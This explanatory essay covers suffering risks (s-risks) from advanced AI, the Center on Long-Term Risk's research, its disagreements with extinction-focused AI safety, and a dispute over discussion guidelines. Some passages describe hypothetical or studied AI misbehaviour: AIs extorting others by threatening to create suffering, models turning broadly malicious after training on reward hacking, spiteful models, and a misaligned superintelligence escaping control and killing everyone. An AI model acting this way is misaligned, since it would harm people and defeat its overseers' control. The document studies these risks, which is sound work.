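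Another possibility is a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most mistakes would produce an AI that is indifferent to it. But an AI trained to reduce suffering has to take suffering into account, and a small error could make it seek more suffering instead of less. In a similar case with much lower stakes, OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible.

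Conflict between powerful AIs could cause vast suffering even if none of them values suffering for its own sake. Althaus and Gloor described a conflict in which one side is compassionate and the other is not, and the uncompassionate side can extort concessions by threatening to create suffering. If the compassionate side refuses to give in, the other may carry out the threat to keep its future threats credible, even though both would have been better off with a deal. DiGiovanni argued that intelligence alone may not prevent this, because the known causes of war between rational people could also apply to AIs.

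These scenarios led FRI's researchers to ask how developers could make the worst failures less likely, even if they cannot get everything right. Althaus and Gloor called this approach "worst-case AI safety". An AI designed this way might still go wrong, but without causing great suffering. Gloor also proposed promoting suffering-focused ethics, opposition to discrimination based on species, and concern for unfamiliar kinds of minds. He warned that promoting these values would achieve little if nobody learned how to give an AI the values they intended, so it would help most among the people likely to control an AI's goals.

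### The agenda at the Center on Long-Term Risk

In 2020 EAF and FRI combined their research under a new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and conflict between AI systems became the main subject. CLR's agenda that year was titled *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. By 2022 CLR was independent of EAF, which went into liquidation at the end of 2024.

CLR's researchers also developed the underlying argument. A common objection to longtermism is that nobody can predict the effects of an action over millions of years. DiGiovanni replied that this may not be necessary, because if the world is likely to settle into a state that lasts for a very long time, such as rule by an AI with fixed goals, it is enough to foresee which actions make a bad state less likely. He admitted that it may still be very hard to tell which states are bad. He also explained that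 CLR concentrates on extreme cases because moving the future from a worst case to an ordinary one could prevent many times more suffering than removing all suffering from an ordinary future.

CLR changed direction again in February 2025, when Taylor and Cook (2025) announced in *2025 Plans* that most of its research would now consist of experiments with large language models. CLR wanted to develop relevant expertise and to work with AI companies and other safety researchers, because it expected many technical measures against s-risks to go through them. It considered studying how models acquire different characters, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and how AI could help with research on strategy. In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, dated 4 December, Cook (2025) reported that CLR had chosen to focus its experiments on how models acquire different characters.

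CLR calls these characters "personas", meaning bundles of traits that tend to occur together. Its researchers contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves maliciously much more generally. They later found that training on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) can have the same effect. They also led work on "inoculation prompting", in which trainers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Researchers at Anthropic found that this helps against the misalignment from reward hacking.

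The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also tested whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, hurting the opponent is the same as winning, so a model could learn to value the harm itself. This work, unpublished at the time of CLR's review, is closer to the old fear of deliberate harm.

CLR's other main agenda is about "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs about to go to war might agree to accept the result the war would have had, without fighting it. Neither would give up any bargaining power, and they would not have to agree on what is fair. But CLR warns that AIs might commit too early to strategies that rule out such an agreement. CLR planned to turn this work into specific requests to AI companies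 in 2026, and by late 2026 DiGiovanni had written plans for 2027. A smaller programme, "strategic readiness", studies when it is safe to act on such ideas and how they might backfire.

The Center on Long-Term Risk still describes its purpose as reducing s-risks from advanced AI. It has kept FRI's focus on worst cases and interest in cooperation, which goes back to Tomasik's bargain with the supporters of space colonisation. Its two main agendas deal with deliberate harm and conflict. Neither focuses on the sentient workers and simulations prominent in Tomasik's and Gloor's essays, or on promoting suffering-focused ethics and concern for animals.

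The newer questions are easier to answer by experiment, because researchers can measure whether a language model behaves spitefully but have no agreed way to tell whether a simulated mind suffers. It is harder to know how much making today's models less spiteful reduces the risk that far more powerful ones will cause astronomical suffering.

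## Where this priority parts from AI safety aimed at preventing extinction

People who worry about s-risks and people who worry about extinction both think that companies could build a superintelligence whose goals turn out wrong, and that nobody might then be able to regain control. Mannino and his co-authors recommended MIRI in 2015 without suggesting that its concerns differed from theirs. The two groups disagree about what would make such a loss of control terrible, and so about which failures to work on first.

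### The case for preventing extinction first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the extinction-focused position its best-known form in 2013. He estimated that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives, even if humanity never leaves Earth and nobody ever runs a mind on a computer. Lowering the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. The figure would be far larger with space colonisation.

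Bostrom also argued, without relying on such numbers, that people may be badly confused about what is valuable and should therefore keep humanity able to find out and act on what it learns. Extinction would end that ability, while a civilisation that survives with factory farms or unjust governments may still get rid of them.

AI became central to this position because it may be the most likely cause of extinction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that developers train today's AI systems without designing their goals in detail. It argues that a superintelligence made this way would probably pursue goals nobody intended, and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an international halt to the development of superintelligence because they believed people would have no second attempt.

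One can accept all this without believing that only happiness is at stake. Fanciullo points out in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several philosophers think humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. Someone who shares that view has a reason to prevent extinction even if the balance of future happiness and suffering is uncertain.

### How much suffering a good future can outweigh

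Bostrom counts future lives as a gain in his arithmetic. If a future also contains terrible lives, this holds only if the good lives can make up for them. DiGiovanni challenged this assumption in 2021, using a problem in population ethics called the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

If value is total happiness minus total suffering, a world where many people live in torment can be better than a world of very happy people and no suffering. The tormented people can even outnumber the happy people in the other world, as long as their world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni found this conclusion much harder to accept than the idea that some suffering can never be outweighed.

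Giving suffering extra weight does not avoid the problem. If a unit of suffering counts a thousand times as much as a unit of happiness, a thousand times as many barely good lives will lead to the same conclusion. Avoiding it requires the stronger view that no amount of happiness can compensate for sufficiently intense suffering. That view has its own difficulties, including the threshold problem Gloor had acknowledged. DiGiovanni conceded that every consistent theory of population ethics requires giving up something very plausible.

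Defenders of the additive view reply that human minds cannot picture a trillion happy lives, so the intuition against the trade is a failure of imagination. DiGiovanni answered that evolution has also biased people the other way, because a species that thought life was not worth its pains would have left few descendants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already made the opposite argument in a 2017 debate, saying that the horror of intense suffering also has an evolutionary origin and is no better a guide to morality than the will to live. If Christiano is right, appeals to evolution weaken both positions about equally.

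In his guide for CLR, DiGiovanni notes that people with different moral views disagree widely about what makes a future good but mostly agree that severe suffering is bad. Someone unsure which view is right could therefore favour reducing s-risks as the safer choice. But Bostrom also wants to keep options open because of moral uncertainty, and that favours preventing extinction. Which response is better depends on what a surviving civilisation would do.

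### Whether survival would mean more suffering or less

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz published the most detailed defence of the extinction-focused answer, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They asked whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it. They assumed that nearly everything at stake lies in futures where people or their descendants colonise space, because those futures contain most of the beings who might ever live.

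They first imagined today's world spread across many planets, and found the result too uncertain to use. Their mathematical model gave a positive value if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, because happy humans then dominate the total. The value turns negative if welfare counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because small wild animals then count for more and many of them probably have bad lives. The two authors had low confidence in several of the model's other assumptions, any of which could also reverse the result.

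Their main argument, which is more abstract, is that future agents will probably value some of the things people now value, or things people are indifferent to, but are very unlikely to want exactly what people now consider bad. If such agents can shape the world as they like, they will produce good things on purpose and bad things mostly by accident, so the future they create has positive expected value on many views.

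Brauner and Grosse-Holz raised other considerations for people who care most about suffering. If humans died out, another species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI could colonise the universe instead, perhaps with worse results. Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. And much of the work to prevent extinction makes other catastrophes less likely and encourages countries to cooperate. Overall, Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered this work anywhere from neutral to extremely good on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

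DiGiovanni replied directly to them in his 2021 critique. He accepted that few agents would want suffering for its own sake, but thought this mattered less than they supposed, because agents who value life, growth or untouched nature could cause enormous suffering in pursuing them. Like Althaus and Gloor, he thought that good futures are harder to achieve than bad ones because what people value is complex. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which a world of only mindless pleasure is not especially good, but a world of only intense pain is very bad.

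Carl Shulman, who had persuaded Tomasik of the case for bargaining, doubted in the 2017 debate that this asymmetry would last. He argued that pain is easier to produce today because animals did not evolve to seek out ways of hurting themselves, and so needed fewer safeguards against it. With full control over a biological or digital nervous system, engineers could probably make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. That would rebut the claim that pain is easier to produce than pleasure, but not the claim that a good life requires much more than pleasure.

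DiGiovanni also compared human colonisation with the alternatives, much as Tomasik had done with aliens. If p is the probability that something else colonises space after humans die out, human survival means less expected suffering only if the alternative would be more than 1/p times as bad as human colonisation. He did not think the evidence justified any confidence that it would be that bad.

The formula works differently for AI than for a pandemic because a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably colonise space itself, which makes p close to 1. The remaining question is whether its future would contain more suffering than a human one. DiGiovanni very tentatively thought it might contain slightly less, because an AI with alien goals may have little use for sentient creatures, while humans may want to spread them. In his guide for CLR, he also gives reasons it might contain more.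 An uncontrolled AI might run sentient simulations without hesitation, and might be more willing to start destructive conflicts. No one has good evidence about how these possibilities balance out.

Some of the estimates are very sensitive to guesses. Brauner and Grosse-Holz calculated that humans would relieve more suffering elsewhere than they created, assuming that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite. DiGiovanni considered 10 to 1 the highest justifiable ratio, and changing only that number reverses the result. Both ratios are guesses because there are no space-faring civilisations to study.

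Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote the other published reply as an exercise, having committed to criticising the claim before they did most of their research. They stressed that "extinction" covers very different events. A pandemic could kill every human and leave wild animals to suffer as before. A disaster that killed all life would end that suffering, and an AI might replace humanity with sentient machines or with nothing sentient at all. Bergman also made the moral argument that nobody has shown that every harm can in principle be offset by a large enough benefit. One of the team still concluded that survival was probably good, reasoning that the best and worst futures matter most and that an AI built to create what people value is much more likely than one built to create what they hate.

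Even Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave up the familiar argument that humanity should survive so that it can decide later whether to colonise space. They thought the worst futures would mostly be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use that option well. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a philosophy master's thesis, makes the same case, which its author learned from people at EAF. DiGiovanni adds that settlers spread across interstellar distances may be unable to coordinate to correct a mistake. Bostrom's point therefore still holds for faults that well-meaning people could correct, but not for a permanent dictatorship or a hostile AI.

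### Why alignment might not be enough

Researchers focused on extinction could reply that they also want to avoid dictatorships and hostile AIs, and that aligning AI with human intentions would help with all of these risks. DiGiovanni agrees that it would help with some s-risks. People who keep control of their AI have time to deliberate before they settle space, and they avoid an AI that sacrifices sentient beings for an arbitrary goal.

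He nevertheless considers alignment insufficient, because an aligned AI does what its users want, and they may not care about digital minds or may want to fill other planets with wildlife. If they are sadistic, a better-aligned AI would more reliably cause the suffering they want. Partial progress could also make near misses more likely. For these reasons, he doubts that ordinary alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

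He also does not think full alignment is necessary. A misaligned AI might ignore human wishes entirely but have no spite or tendency to carry out cruel threats. Steering an AI away from those traits could be easier than giving it the full set of human values. DiGiovanni adds the condition that these smaller problems must be hard or obscure enough that other developers would not solve them anyway.

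The clearest practical difference between the camps is how much they value making a deadly AI less spiteful. A researcher trying to prevent extinction gains little from this, because everyone dies either way. For the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which focuses on suffering, it could make an enormous difference. CLR's *Research* page describes its goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI, without limiting the work to alignment.

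### Whether s-risks are likely and preventable enough

A separate priority also needs a real chance of success. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk given for FRI at a conference in Boston, introduced the subject to effective altruists who had not heard of it and started the debate in which Christiano and Shulman took part. One alarmed reader thought that an s-risk could be a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and asked why everybody shouldn't work on s-risks.

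Christiano did not accept the figure of a million. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction risks and that the available work against them was perhaps 10 times less effective. By those estimates, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction to deserve equal effort. Someone strongly focused on suffering might believe that, but someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally probably would not, because the loss of a flourishing future is also enormous.

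He also questioned the scenarios, arguing that only suffering someone had deliberately optimised would matter much on this scale. The only likely causes of it seemed to him to be conflict, which the talk had covered, and things nobody had thought of. The best remedy he could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, but he thought that could mostly wait, unlike alignment.

Christiano also suspected that most s-risks arise because civilisations that hate suffering exist, since threats to create suffering work only against those who hate it. Having more such civilisations might therefore not help, which is awkward for anyone who promotes concern about suffering. Wei Dai, another participant, thought it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering overall, and wanted humanity to survive until it understood the question better.

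Gloor, a researcher at FRI, conceded in his reply that he was confident in putting s-risks first only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness. He thought most of the bad futures near a good one would contain accidental rather than optimised suffering, which would make them less extreme. For this reason, he and his colleagues had deliberately written the 2016 article in a balanced way.

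Gloor explained why the field is difficult some years later, after CLR had begun working with language models. Most altruistic research starts with a known problem and looks for a solution, but he and his colleagues had started with the worst thing they could imagine and looked for ways it might happen. Researchers who work this way are prone to overrate the dangers they find, and they can't be sure that anyone can do something about them. They also have to forecast events in a world already transformed by AI, which is far beyond what good forecasters have shown they can do.

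Gloor still thought, as he had in 2016, that shaping the goals of the first powerful AIs could have a lasting influence. Developers might, for example, prevent vindictive tendencies or design an AI's goals so that no small error could make it seek the outcomes it was meant to avoid. Both require a detailed understanding of how AI systems work, so he thought alignment researchers could be better placed to reduce s-risks than the people who had worried about them longest, many of whom had come to the subject through ethics.

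Gloor thought the net effect of ordinary alignment work on s-risks was unclear and probably smaller than that of work aimed directly at them. He proposed that longtermists fund a mixture of work that would advance alignment and also reduce s-risks. He allowed that it might be too early for specific safeguards, in which case he thought alignment researchers should at least watch for when such safeguards become feasible.

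Christiano and Gloor have different priorities, but both think conflict is a central danger and doubt that the early s-risk researchers had good practical options. Christiano's factors of 100 and 10 were rough guesses, and no one can test the first. The second may have changed since 2017, now that CLR can run experiments on language models. DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, and he bases more of his case on how few people work on them.

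### What the two camps can do together

Neither camp wants AI companies to race each other, AIs to fight wars or sadists to control advanced technology, so they can cooperate to prevent all three without agreeing about ethics. The obvious threat to this cooperation is the suspicion that someone who expects a terrible future would prefer extinction.

Suffering-focused authors firmly reject trying to bring about extinction. DiGiovanni argued that violence would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray people who hold other values, and make disasters short of extinction more likely. Survivors of such a disaster might be crueller and less cooperative when they later develop advanced technology. However, he considered it reasonable for someone with his doubts to decide not to work on extinction risks.

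EAF turned the rejection into written advice in 2019, more than two years after Mannino left. Vollmer, Torges, Gloor and Althaus (2019) wrote *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* for everyone writing about reducing long-term suffering, whether in scholarly work or on social media. They feared that a person might try to cause extinction after combining three beliefs: that the future will contain more bad than good, that one should act on one's own calculations against common sense and everybody else's wishes, and that one should follow ideas wherever they lead. They wrote that such an attempt would be wrong by ordinary moral standards and would very likely fail or backfire and so increase suffering.

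Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks and, in general, not to discuss how the future could be bad overall. Writers who did discuss it were asked to include some of the best opposing arguments and to avoid vivid descriptions of suffering unless they were essential. Where honesty conflicted with cooperation, they were told to choose honesty. Vollmer and colleagues also said that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive.

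Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of effective altruism, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for those focused on preventing extinction. He asked writers to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering, and not to suggest that longtermism is only about survival. He also asked them to say when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average or that creating happy generations is valuable. Where the audience was suitable, they could discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms. MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Bostrom and several others endorsed the document.

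Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked at FRI, objected strongly (Knutsson 2019). He received both documents in July 2019, the month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million. Beckstead was one of the two people who had investigated the grant, and the EAF document suggested that writers cite his dissertation, which defends the high value of humanity's long-term survival. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have been made without the guidelines. Another conversation gave him the impression that he could expect funding if he followed them. He thought money was being used to silence pessimistic philosophy, and asked FRI to remove him from its website.

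Knutsson also wrote that Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper was about whether certain moral theories imply that one should destroy the world. Knutsson refused, and Torges let the matter drop. Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and it referred him to its public description of the grant. According to Knutsson's (2019) summary of his messages with Torges, EAF first said it could share nothing further and then said it did not want to engage with him on the issue.

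EAF published both sets of guidelines that December and admitted that it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically. It said it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave the grant as an example. Spread over two years, the grant would cover about half of the $994,000 that EAF had budgeted for 2020. These facts support Knutsson's claim that the guidelines and the money were connected, but do not establish that the grant was conditional on the guidelines.

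Another critic thought the exchange was unequal because people who value happiness and suffering equally already agree that astronomical suffering is terrible. They give up little by mentioning it, whereas suffering-focused writers had to present the case against their own ethics. EAF replied that both documents call for moral uncertainty and for arguments important to the other side. It added that balanced writing persuades effective altruists better, that most of the feedback had been positive, and that it would review the arrangement after a year.

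The texts support part of the complaint. Beckstead asked his side to expose its contestable moral assumptions, which is more than the critic acknowledged. But EAF recommended that its side generally avoid arguing that the future will be bad, and Beckstead did not ask anyone to avoid arguing that it will be good. EAF had a reason for the difference, since optimism gives no one a motive to end the world. Still, its recommendation constrained philosophers such as Knutsson, who wanted to discuss the overall value of the future.

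EAF also revised its definition of s-risks, partly for the sake of these relations. An earlier version was based only on the absolute scale of the suffering, so a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes had headaches could have counted. Gloor later explained that this had put people off because it seemed to imply that such a future should be prevented. The new definition removed that implication by measuring the suffering relative to other expected suffering.
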